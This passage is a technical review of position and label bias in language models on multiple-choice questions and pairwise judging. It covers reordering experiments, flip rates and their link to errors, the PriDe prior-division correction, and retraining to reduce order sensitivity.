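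Reversing the labels is a cleaner way to separate position bias from label bias. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models numbered lists of 5 to 160 options and found that the models increasingly chose early options as the lists grew. With 160 possible diagnoses for a hospital patient, Phi-4-mini made 69% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Llama 3.1 8B 81% and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the right answers were spread evenly through the list. The researchers then numbered the lists backwards, so that a preference for small numbers would shift choices toward the end. The models still favored early options on all three datasets tested.

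This is strong evidence of position bias in those models, but longer lists also made them less sure of the right answer, as its lead over the best wrong option shrank. A constant bias toward early options would change more answers when that lead is small. For GPT-5.4, the study measured only accuracy, which fell from 98.5% with five diagnoses to 77.5% with 160, so it is unknown whether that model also favored early options.

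### Estimating a bias and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that a model's probability for each letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option beside that letter)

The prior is how strongly the model favors a letter before it considers the options. It also includes position bias, since A always comes first. PriDe assumes that the belief is the same in every order. With two options, this is the same as the order-term model, where b is the log of the ratio of A's prior to B's.

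1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all K cyclic rotations, recording the probability of every letter.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Every option has stood beside every letter once, so the options contribute the same amount to each average, and only the prior makes the averages differ.
3. Convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to one, and average these over the sampled questions to get a single prior for the model.
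4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the option with the largest result.

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The model gives label A 78% when it is attached to X and 39% when it is attached to Y, so label B gets 22% in the first case and 61% in the second. Averaging each label's log-probabilities gives −0.6 for A and −1.0 for B, which convert to a prior of 60% for A and 40% for B. On a new question, the model gives A 55% and B 45%. Dividing by the prior gives 0.92 for A and 1.13 for B, so the corrected answer is B. The method requires the model's probabilities but no answer key.

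PriDe cannot remove a bias that differs between questions, because it divides every answer by the same prior. If opposite biases cancel out across questions, the average prior is even and the correction does nothing. If the bias favors A on most questions, the correction makes the bias worse on the exceptions. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's letter biases were moderately similar across subjects, which partly justifies a shared prior. But adding five worked examples to the prompt turned one model's bias against C into a bias toward it, so a prior estimated with one prompt may be wrong for another. PriDe also doesn't remove response noise or any effect that options have on their neighbors in the list.

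Dividing out a bias doesn't make a model more certain. Without noise, a model with no bias left picks the same answer in every order, even if it favors that answer by only 52% to 48%. A low flip rate after correction therefore doesn't show that the model gives its answers high probability.

### Sizes in recent models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues moved the right answer to each of four positions in turn and compared the models' accuracy at each. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, in five languages. The option letters stayed in order, so the results combine position and label bias. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for six of the models. The models answered directly in the first column and were prompted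 to think step by step in the others.

| Model | English, direct | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
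| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have much less bias holds at the extremes of size, but size predicts bias poorly in between. When answering directly in English, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its predecessor. GPT-5.2 had a small gap in English but not in Chinese, so a small gap in English doesn't guarantee one in other languages.

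These gaps also set a minimum for the flip rate. If accuracy differs by 20.8 points between two positions, the model must have changed its answer on at least 20.8% of questions. The flip rate can be high even when the gap is small, because answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

The study also describes models that reason at length before answering as "almost immune" to position bias. It tested this on only two models, both from DeepSeek. Reasoning reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias without it, so the evidence for the claim comes mainly from one model.

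*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each model answered 1,037 five-option questions, with the options in their original order and in one shuffled order. Shuffling changed whether GPT-5 answered correctly on 0.5% of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.7% and Claude Opus 4 on 1.1%. For DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B, the rate ranged from 2.4% to 6.2%. For two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it was 25% and 30%.

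GPT-5 answered so accurately that its flip rate could not have exceeded 2.5%. The test therefore shows that order hardly affects its LSAT score, but not how it would behave on questions it often gets wrong.

After the shuffle, the small models gained about as many right answers as they lost. Ku takes this balance as a sign of random responding, though a biased model would show it too, because a shuffle moves right answers into favored positions about as often as out of them. Ku's other measurements are better evidence for noise. The small models chose the five letters about equally often. When Ku asked each question five times, the smaller one gave five identical answers on only 35% of questions. On the other 65%, at least four of the ten pairs of answers disagreed, so two repeats disagreed on at least a quarter of all questions on average. Noise could account for most of the changes after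 the shuffle.

Ok and colleagues found a clear effect of reordering in GPT-6 Luna but none in GPT-6.1 Sol, so results from the small models can't be assumed to hold for the strongest ones, or results from GPT-5 for its successors.

### Biases that vary between judges and questions

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated an order term for each of three language-model judges that compared pairs of news summaries in both orders. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means the judge favors the summary listed second. Their formula counts the term twice in the log-odds, so b is −0.22, −1.14 and −4.7, respectively. If two summaries were equally good and the judges had to pick one, they would pick the first 45%, 24% and 1% of the time.

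Claude Haiku 4.5's raw answers were inconsistent between the two orders on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one. A correction estimated on one judge would not work for another.

A single model can also have different biases on different tasks. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They repeated two studies from an article on survey responses. In one, JEV judged which of two explanations of interest rates showed more knowledge. In the other, it judged which of two predictions about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty. Each study had around 30,000 pairs, and JEV judged every pair in both orders.

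JEV flipped on 8.8% of the interest-rate pairs and 8.5% of the debt-ceiling pairs. Order shifted probability toward the second statement by an average of 3.6 percentage points in the interest-rate study, but toward the first by only 0.3 points in the debt-ceiling study. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 493 requests exactly, JEV chose the same winner 98.6% of the time, so response noise explains only a small part of either flip rate. Order must therefore have shifted some debt-ceiling pairs toward the first statement and others toward the second.

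The favored position can also depend on the options. In some other experiments, it reversed depending on the quality of the options. In others, judges favored whichever text was next to the source article.

For the interest-rate pairs, Denney and DiGiuseppe also sorted the results by the probability JEV assigned to the statement it chose. That probability could be below 50% because "equal" was a third possible answer, though the table leaves out pairs for which JEV answered "equal".

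| Probability of the chosen statement | Pairs | Flip rate | Pull toward the second statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5,537 | 36.6% | 11.0 points |
| 50–70% | 2,984 | 11.5% | 7.2 points |
| 70–85% | 2,881 | 1.4% | 2.6 points |
| 85–95% | 3,862 | 0.03% | 0.8 points |
| Above 95% | 12,103 | 0% | 0.05 points |

About 84% of the flips came from the pairs in the top row. A constant order term would also change probabilities less when a preference is strong, but JEV's decline is steeper. A b of −0.45 would produce a pull of 11 points between evenly matched statements and almost 8 points on a statement with a probability of 78%. JEV's pull in that range was about a third as large. Its order effect therefore seems to weaken as its preference strengthens, as it would if position mattered mainly in close calls. But opposite biases that cancel out among the clearer pairs could produce the same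 averages.

### Cause and uncertainty

Order has a causal effect on a model's answers if changing only the order of the options changes the answers more often than repeating the same prompt does. JEV meets this standard, as do the two Llama 2 models on Winogrande, where one kind of change reversed nearly every answer and the other affected far fewer.

In the order-term model, a flip shows only that the judge's preference is weaker than its position bias, not how unsure the judge was. A flip by DeepSeek-V4-Flash would mean that it was nearly indifferent and would pick its preferred answer at most 55% of the time without position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 could flip even if it would pick its preferred answer 99% of the time without that bias.

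Even this reading depends on the order-term model. If Claude Haiku 4.5 instead picks the second summary whenever it is undecided, the same answers would mean it was undecided about most pairs. The judges could call a pair a tie, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but a judge may avoid ties even when it is undecided.

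## Whether answers that change with order are more often wrong

If a model changes its answer because it doesn't know which option is right, it should be wrong more often on the questions where it flips. Researchers can check this with just an answer key, and flips and errors usually go together. This link doesn't by itself show that the model is uncertain, because guessing, position bias and the way researchers count errors can also produce it.

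### The 2023 conjecture

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five benchmarks with three to five options per question. They conjectured that a model changes its answer when the options are reordered only if it is both uncertain and biased toward certain positions, and they gave three pieces of evidence for the part about uncertainty.

One study found a correlation between order sensitivity and error rate. It tested each question with ten random orders of the options, or all six orders if there were three options, and used the answer key to pick the best and worst order for each question separately. The "sensitivity gap" is the accuracy with the best orders minus the accuracy with the worst. GPT-4 normally scored 92% on a logic benchmark and had a gap of 13 points there. On abstract algebra, it scored 57% with a gap of 53 points, and InstructGPT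 scored 33% with a gap of 70 points.

Because the gap depends on the answer key, it partly measures error. A question adds to the gap only if the model gets it right in one order and wrong in another, so switching between two wrong options adds nothing, and a model that never makes mistakes has a gap of zero. A model that guessed at random among four options would have a gap of 94 points over ten orders, since it would almost always be right at least once and almost never be right all ten times. The correlation could therefore appear even in models with no position bias.

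Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that InstructGPT was sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. InstructGPT's gaps of 43 to 74 points mean that it was sensitive on 43% to 74% of all questions, so an overlap of about 60% is roughly what one would expect if the two models' sensitive questions were unrelated. The overlap is therefore little evidence that the same questions are hard for both models.

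When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. There is no matching figure for the stable questions, though, and a model that answers yes to almost everything would give the same result.

The 2024 version of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's paper has better evidence, because it compares order-sensitive questions with stable ones. On all five benchmarks, GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a significantly lower probability when the question was order-sensitive. They also measured how widely GPT-4's answers to each question spread over ten random orders. The wider the spread, the less probability GPT-4 had given its original answer, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.70. Neither result uses the answer key, so neither can be an arithmetic consequence of GPT-4's errors.

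To test for position bias, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had each model rank the options, then placed the right answer and its strongest rival at chosen positions in the list. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 did better with the right answer at A and the rival at E than with the two swapped, and the difference was 63% of the full sensitivity gap. Across both models and all five benchmarks, such swaps accounted for 20% to 72% of the gap. GPT-4 favored the earlier position and InstructGPT the later one. The placements were chosen after seeing which reorderings had changed the models' answers, so the percentages may be too high. Still, effects this large are hard to explain without some position or label bias.

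Decent evidence also suggests that flips mostly involve the top few options. When the researchers removed all but GPT-4's top two options, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA went from 84.3% to 84.2%. This shows only that the other options had rarely mattered, though the researchers took it as a sign of position bias. Huang and colleagues later found that in over 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers was among the three options the model rated highest when it saw them one at a time.

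A majority vote over ten random orders raised GPT-4's accuracy by up to 2 points and InstructGPT's by up to 8. It's unclear how much of the gain came from varying the order, because a vote over ten answers to the same prompt might have helped too.

### Reordered calls and identical calls

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, ran that missing control on JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked 1,987 four-option questions in all four rotations, and also asked each question four times with the same prompt. To keep the repeats independent, they shuffled the calls so that identical ones were never consecutive.

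JEV changed its answer on 37.4% of the questions across the four rotations, but on only 9.2% across the four identical calls. On a second set of 1,273 questions, which were easier for JEV, the figures were 10.6% and 2.4%. A further experiment made three calls per rotation on 500 questions from each set. On the harder set, 7.8% of answers disagreed within a rotation and 37.8% between rotations. Response noise therefore explains only about a quarter of JEV's flip rate.

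On the harder questions, JEV's answer in the original order was wrong 62.5% of the time when its answer was unstable across rotations and 21.3% of the time when it was stable, so unstable answers were almost three times as likely to be wrong. However, stable answers still accounted for 36% of all the errors because there were more of them. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the instability, since it differed by only 0.8 points between the best and worst rotations.

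The errors came with a preference for the first option, which got 34.8% of JEV's choices on the harder set although it was the correct answer only 26.6% of the time. To separate the effect of position from that of the label, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares replaced the letters with symbols that have no natural order. The first option still got 36.1% of the choices, so the preference doesn't depend on the letter A. When they shuffled the letters among the positions, the first position got 30.5% of the choices and the letter A got 31.2%. They call the preference mainly positional, but the shuffled result suggests that the letter A had a similar effect, at least when the letters were out of order.

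JEV favored the first option only when its highest probability was low. When that probability was below 50%, JEV chose the first option 42.5% of the time, though that option was right only 21.8% of the time. When it was at least 90%, JEV did not choose the first option more often than that option was right. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture predicts this pattern, but so does an order term of constant size.

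On the easier set, JEV showed no detectable preference for the first option, yet reordering the options still changed its answers about four times as often as repeating the question did. The effect of order on that set probably varied from question to question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected it did for GPT-4.

If option order causes some of the errors, averaging over different orders should remove them. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares matched JEV's probabilities to the options and averaged them over the four rotations. On the harder set, this raised accuracy by 3.8 points, from 63.3% to 67.1%. Averaging four identical calls gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance. So order does cause some of JEV's mistakes on these questions. On the easier set, averaging the rotations gained only 0.5 points.

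The extra calls helped mainly on questions where JEV's confidence was low. Averaging over rotations for only the lowest-confidence 40% of the harder questions gave 67.0% accuracy, nearly the full gain, with 2.2 calls per question instead of four. Doing the same for an equal number of randomly chosen questions gave 64.8%.

Averaging can't change an answer that has the highest probability in every rotation, so the whole gain came from the unstable questions. The overall gain of 3.8 points means JEV's error rate on those questions fell from 62.5% to about 52%, still far above the 21% for stable questions. Most of the mistakes on unstable questions were not caused by an unlucky order, because JEV still gave a wrong answer the highest probability after averaging.

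### How large a difference guessing produces

Some difference in error rates is almost inevitable, because a model that changes its answer must be wrong in at least one order. To find out how much of the difference this explains, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares simulated a chooser with the same accuracy and consistency as JEV but no position preference. On the harder set, the simulated chooser's unstable answers were wrong 5.43 times as often as its stable ones, compared with 2.93 times for JEV. On the easier set, the ratios were 10.03 for the simulated chooser and 4.64 for JEV. JEV's flips therefore predicted its errors less well than the simulated chooser's flips did, and Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares reject a causal interpretation of the link.

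A toy example shows how a model can get such a ratio even when the position of the options doesn't affect its choices. Suppose the model knows the answers to half the questions. On those, it picks the right option 97% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 1% of the time. On the other half it guesses, picking each option 25% of the time. We ask every question four times, and each answer is an independent draw.

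The model gives the same answer all four times on about 89% of the questions where it has a 97% chance of being right (0.97⁴), but on only 1.6% of those where it guesses at random. About nine in ten of the unstable questions are therefore guesses, and guesses are wrong three times out of four. The model's first answer is wrong on 70% of the unstable questions and about 1% of the stable ones, even though the order of the options has no effect on any of its answers.

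Now suppose the model is also confidently mistaken about some questions, and on each picks the same wrong option 97% of the time. Its answers are as stable on these questions as on those it knows.

| Known | Guessed | Confidently mistaken | Flip rate over four draws | Wrong when unstable | Wrong when stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 55% | 70% | 1% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 55% | 71% | 21% |
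| 30% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 73% | 41% |

If the model has false beliefs about one question in ten, the ratio of the two error rates falls from 54 to 3.4. If it has false beliefs about one in five, the ratio falls to 1.8. The flip rate and the amount of guessing stay the same. A weak link between flips and errors may therefore mean only that the model has many false beliefs, even if every flip comes from uncertainty.

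The same applies to the comparison with JEV. A ratio of 5.43 implies that the simulated chooser was wrong on about 75% of its unstable questions and 14% of its stable ones, while JEV was wrong on 62.5% and 21.3%. JEV may have more false beliefs than the simulated chooser, or position bias may have made it flip on questions it mostly knew. The error rates can't show which explanation is right, because the two have the same accuracy and flip rate, so a lower error rate on unstable questions necessarily means a higher one on stable questions.

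Even a chooser with no position preference can reproduce JEV's figures. Suppose it knows 55% of the answers, guesses among all four options on 22% of the questions, guesses between the right answer and one other on 9%, and is confidently wrong on 14%. Over four independent draws, it changes its answer on 37% of the questions and gets 63% right. It is wrong on 62% of the unstable questions and 21% of the stable ones.

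But this chooser would also change its answer on 37% of the questions if we repeated the same prompt four times, whereas JEV did so on 9%. We need the results from these repeated prompts to show that order affects JEV, because the error rates alone can't show it.

### Answers that are stable but wrong

Other studies have found the same pattern as in JEV: unstable answers were wrong more often, but many stable answers were wrong too. *Maya a1* tested Laya, which also writes no text, on 951 questions. It used every rotation of the options for questions with three or five options, and six random orders for questions with twelve. Laya's average accuracy was 41.6% on the questions where its answer changed with the order and 78.6% on the rest.

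In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about finance. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the question or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They scored the agreement among the answers to the original question and its three variants from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent. The odds of an error were about eight times higher for inconsistent answers, but 60% of the wrong answers were consistent.

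| Study | Model | Wrong when unstable | Wrong when stable | Share of errors that were stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares | JEV, harder set | 62.5% | 21.3% | 36% |
| *Maya a1* | Laya | 58% | 21% | 51% |
| *Maya a1* | Laya after further training | 56% | 10% | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 6% | 60% |

The last row covers all ten kinds of alteration, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. For reordering alone, GPT-5.5 was consistently wrong on 4.4% of questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 5.3%. In all 136 of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues stress this, but it follows from their scoring, because one different answer out of four gives a score of 0.59, which is below the threshold.

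Further training made Laya more accurate and less sensitive to order. The number of wrong answers that stayed the same under reordering fell from about 150 to 90, but the number that changed fell by a larger proportion, so a reordering test would have caught a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Evidence from repeated answers suggests that the same may happen as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong and counted how often all 15 repeated the same mistake. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small models, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. A detector that looks for variation among a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors and 0.46 for its repeated ones. The low second figure is expected,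 because the answers don't vary when a model repeats the same error.

Reasoning may make models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning step. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers to the same question matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Matches became more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, and in all nine that Althoubi could repeat on questions that both modes often got wrong. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they had fewer errors to repeat. However, neither Althoubi nor Tan and colleagues reordered the options, and a model that gives the same answer each time it is asked can still change that answer when the order changes.

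*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer to a GPQA Diamond question in at least 80% of 50 samples, and that 48% of those answers were wrong. Ding then put the answer options for 48 of the questions in two new random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same option in all three orders on only 56% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A reordering test can therefore expose some errors that look stable when the same question is repeated.

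Difficulty affects both stability and accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much stability adds as a sign of accuracy. Laya flipped on 89% of 28 Tamil questions and averaged 36% correct, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. It never flipped on 28 Spanish questions but got eight wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar problem when AI agents repeated the same tasks. They succeeded more often on tasks where their actions varied little, but on hard tasks 52 of 61 consistent results were wrong. About 30% of those failures were only mismatches in wording, and the rest were real mistakes.

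Some stable "errors" may also be right answers that a faulty key marks as wrong. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions, and all four models were marked wrong on six of them. On one of these, the key was B and every model chose D. Faulty keys probably explain few of the errors that Tan and colleagues studied, though. If Qwen2.5 14B kept giving the same "wrong" answer because the key was faulty, another capable model should usually have given that answer too, but Llama 3.1 70B did so only 9.6% of the time.

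Answers can become more stable without becoming much more accurate. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks a question with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. This reduced flips considerably and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with a stable wrong answer rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the stable wrong answer was the option the model had already chosen most often.

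In an extreme case, Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions without seeing the options, then used a text-similarity program to choose the option closest to its answer. The order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell from 82% to 47%.

### What a link with error can establish

Position bias can strongly link flips to errors even in a model with no uncertainty. For example, a model might have learned the correct answer to every question but, on 30% of them, pick the first option regardless of its content. Over four rotations, it would flip on exactly those questions. If the correct answers were spread evenly across positions, it would be wrong on 75% of those questions in any one order and on none of the rest. Its flips would be a better guide to its errors than JEV's are.

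The toy model that guessed on half the questions had nearly the same error rates, 70% and 1%, even though it had no position bias. We therefore can't tell the two models apart by their error rates, but we can by asking the questions again in the same order, since only the biased model would repeat its answers.

For JEV, at least, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's combination of uncertainty and bias fits better than either one alone. JEV usually repeated its answer when the order stayed the same, so guessing afresh each time can't explain most of its flips. But it still got about half of the unstable questions wrong after averaging over the rotations, so position bias can't explain most of its errors on those questions.

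This conclusion depends on averaging removing most of the effect of order. Some of the bias could remain after averaging if it changed with the arrangement of all four options, instead of adding a fixed amount to each position.

More accurate models tend to change their answers less often when the options are reordered, but this doesn't settle whether the answers that change are more often wrong. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate over all rotations. Accuracy limits the flip rate, but that doesn't fully explain the correlation, which also appeared where the limit had no effect and when they measured accuracy and flips on different questions. However, a more accurate model may also have less position bias, and either difference could reduce its flip rate.

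A better approach is to compare questions on which the model is equally accurate. Ok and colleagues did this by looking only at questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. The model still flipped more often when its two leading options had similar probabilities. Accuracy was zero on all of these questions, so the link between flips and errors does not fully explain the link between flips and close probabilities. It remains unknown whether the model's uncertainty causes those flips.

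## Experiments that change uncertainty or order sensitivity

Experiments can help identify what causes flips by changing one factor at a time. In the order-term model without noise, an answer flips when the latent difference Δ is smaller than the order term b. Researchers can try to cause flips by making a question harder, which shrinks Δ, or to prevent them by making the model less sensitive to order, which shrinks b. If shrinking b removes flips without making the model more certain, then flips don't measure only uncertainty.

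### Taking away the evidence

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested three increasingly hard versions of the same questions. They started with 7,609 Italian questions about short passages and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer for each. In the low-uncertainty version, the prompt included the passage and both answers. The medium version left out the passage, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The high-uncertainty version also left out the passage, and it offered two wrong answers unrelated to the question.

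The researchers added two sets of English texts that call for judgment. One has 14,346 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web. Human raters had scored one answer in each pair higher. The other has 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind, and the model had to pick the more persuasive reply without seeing the original post. Five models judged every pair in both orders.

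The study uses two measures. Position consistency is the share of questions on which a model picks the same answer in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness, despite its name, rises with bias, from 0 when a model favors neither position to 1 when it always picks the same position. A model that flips often would still score 0 if its flips favored the first and second positions equally often.

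On both measures, the models became more biased as uncertainty rose. To indicate the size of the effect, the table shows accuracy with the better answer listed first minus accuracy with it listed second, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favors the first position. For the off-topic pairs, the researchers arbitrarily counted one answer as correct.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Off-topic answers | WebGPT | Persuasive replies |
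|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

The accuracy gap between the two answer orders widened for all five models when the passage was removed, and again when both answers were off topic. Response noise alone can't explain this, because it would lower accuracy equally in both orders. Invalid replies explain part of Llama's gap without the passage, since Llama gave 2,026 of them when the correct answer came second and 507 when it came first.

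Removing the passage is the best test of epistemic uncertainty here, because the model lost information while the questions and answers stayed the same. The instruction also changed slightly, from choosing the correct answer to choosing the more plausible one if neither seemed correct. For the off-topic pairs, no further knowledge would make either answer right, so a model's choice between them is closer to indifference than to epistemic uncertainty. Llama and Gemini 2 gave neither letter on 22% to 25% of the prompts.

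Labruna and colleagues describe the growth in bias as exponential, but their three levels of uncertainty have no numerical scale, so the data can't show the shape of the growth. High accuracy can also hide a bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test that ran four models under every answer order and detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

The experiment also changed more than uncertainty. A constant order term would push every choice in the same direction, however hard the question. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2 instead switched from favoring the first answer to favoring the second as the questions got harder, and Phi-4 switched twice. All five models favored the second persuasive reply, although four favored the first answer on WebGPT. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows the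 one it rebuts. If so, the models use position as a clue about quality on that task, though a misleading one.

### Adding options

Huang and colleagues made questions harder by lengthening the list of options. They asked models to identify the intent behind a bank customer's message or the topic of a newsgroup post, with 300 questions of each kind. They listed the correct label with between 1 and 19 wrong ones, then shuffled each list once. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, Qwen3-8B's flip rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0% on the banking questions and from 5.3% to 18.7% on the newsgroup questions. Its accuracy on the banking questions fell from 95% to 73%.

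A longer list also gives order more ways to affect the answer, so the flip rate could rise even if the model were no less certain. To check this, we need a measure of certainty that order can't affect, such as the probabilities that Huang and colleagues get by showing the model one option at a time. We call the largest of these probabilities the model's order-free certainty. The table shows how it relates to Qwen3-8B's flips.

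| Order-free certainty | Share of questions, 2 options | Share of questions, 20 options | Flip rate, 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 7% | 24% | 38% |
| 90–99.9% | 11% | 33% | about 17% |
| At least 99.9% | 82% | 43% | 7% |

By a rough estimate, lower certainty explains about 60% of the rise in the flip rate from about 5% with two options to 18% with 20. If questions at each level of certainty flipped as often with two options as with 20, the flip rate with two options would be 0.07 × 38% + 0.11 × 17% + 0.82 × 7%, or about 10%. The difference between 10% and 18% is about 60% of the full rise. The rest may come from stronger order effects in longer lists, or from the shuffling itself, because a random shuffle of two options leaves them in place half the time unless the experimenter rules that out.

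Another experiment shows that a fixed bonus for each position can't fully explain these flips. Huang and colleagues kept the three options with the highest order-free scores in place, with the same letters, and shuffled the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as shuffling only the top three did (14.0%). The order of the other 17 options affected the model's choice even though it usually gave them almost no probability when they were shown alone.

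*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) also found more sensitivity with longer lists. The researchers tested decision models, which, like JEV, return a probability for each option without writing text. The share of questions that OpenAI's Decisions API got right in every tested order was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. But the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, so the model had many more chances to get a question wrong with longer lists, and the comparison exaggerates the effect.

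### Equally unsure, but less sensitive to order

A model can be unsure more often than another and still change its answer less often when the options are reordered. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests on Gemma 4 12B, using the same 600 questions with 20 options. Gemma's order-free certainty was below 90% on 173 questions, compared with 142 for Qwen3-8B, but Gemma changed its answers less often.

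| Order-free certainty | Qwen3-8B flip rate | Gemma 4 12B flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 38.0% | 20.2% |
| At least 90% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| All questions | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Flip rate would suggest that Gemma was the more certain model, while the order-free measure suggests that it was slightly less certain. The comparison isn't perfect, because 90% may not mean the same thing for both models. One of them might be more inclined to answer "yes". But this tendency would have to explain a nearly twofold difference in flips among the uncertain questions, and within each model, lower certainty still went with more flips.

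### Retraining Laya

The second kind of experiment tries to change order sensitivity without changing what the model knows. *Maya a1* does this with Laya, a small decision model that puts a marker before each option and computes a score at each marker. The researchers retrained Laya on 2,818 examples in three ways. One version was trained with the options always in their original order, and another with the options randomly reshuffled on each pass through the data.

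The third version used a parallel layout, which Laya's developers had written but not used in any released model. In this layout, every option has the same starting position, and the model reads each option without information from the others. The researchers also trained this version on shuffled options. They tested all the versions on the same 951 questions, in three to six orders each.

| Version | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
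|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Retrained, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Retrained, shuffled options | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Retrained, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

The drop from 25.8% to 11.4% is ambiguous because Laya also became much more accurate, and therefore less uncertain. The three retrained versions are a better comparison because their accuracy is nearly the same. Among these, the version with a fixed order flipped more than 20 times as often as the one with the parallel layout.

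The benefit of shuffling is less certain. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence for a benefit in another model. They measured the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every order. After four passes through the training data, the gap was 14.2 points with fixed orders and 9.5 with shuffled ones. It was 10.4 points after one pass, so shuffling mostly prevented the extra order sensitivity that came from repeating the same orders.

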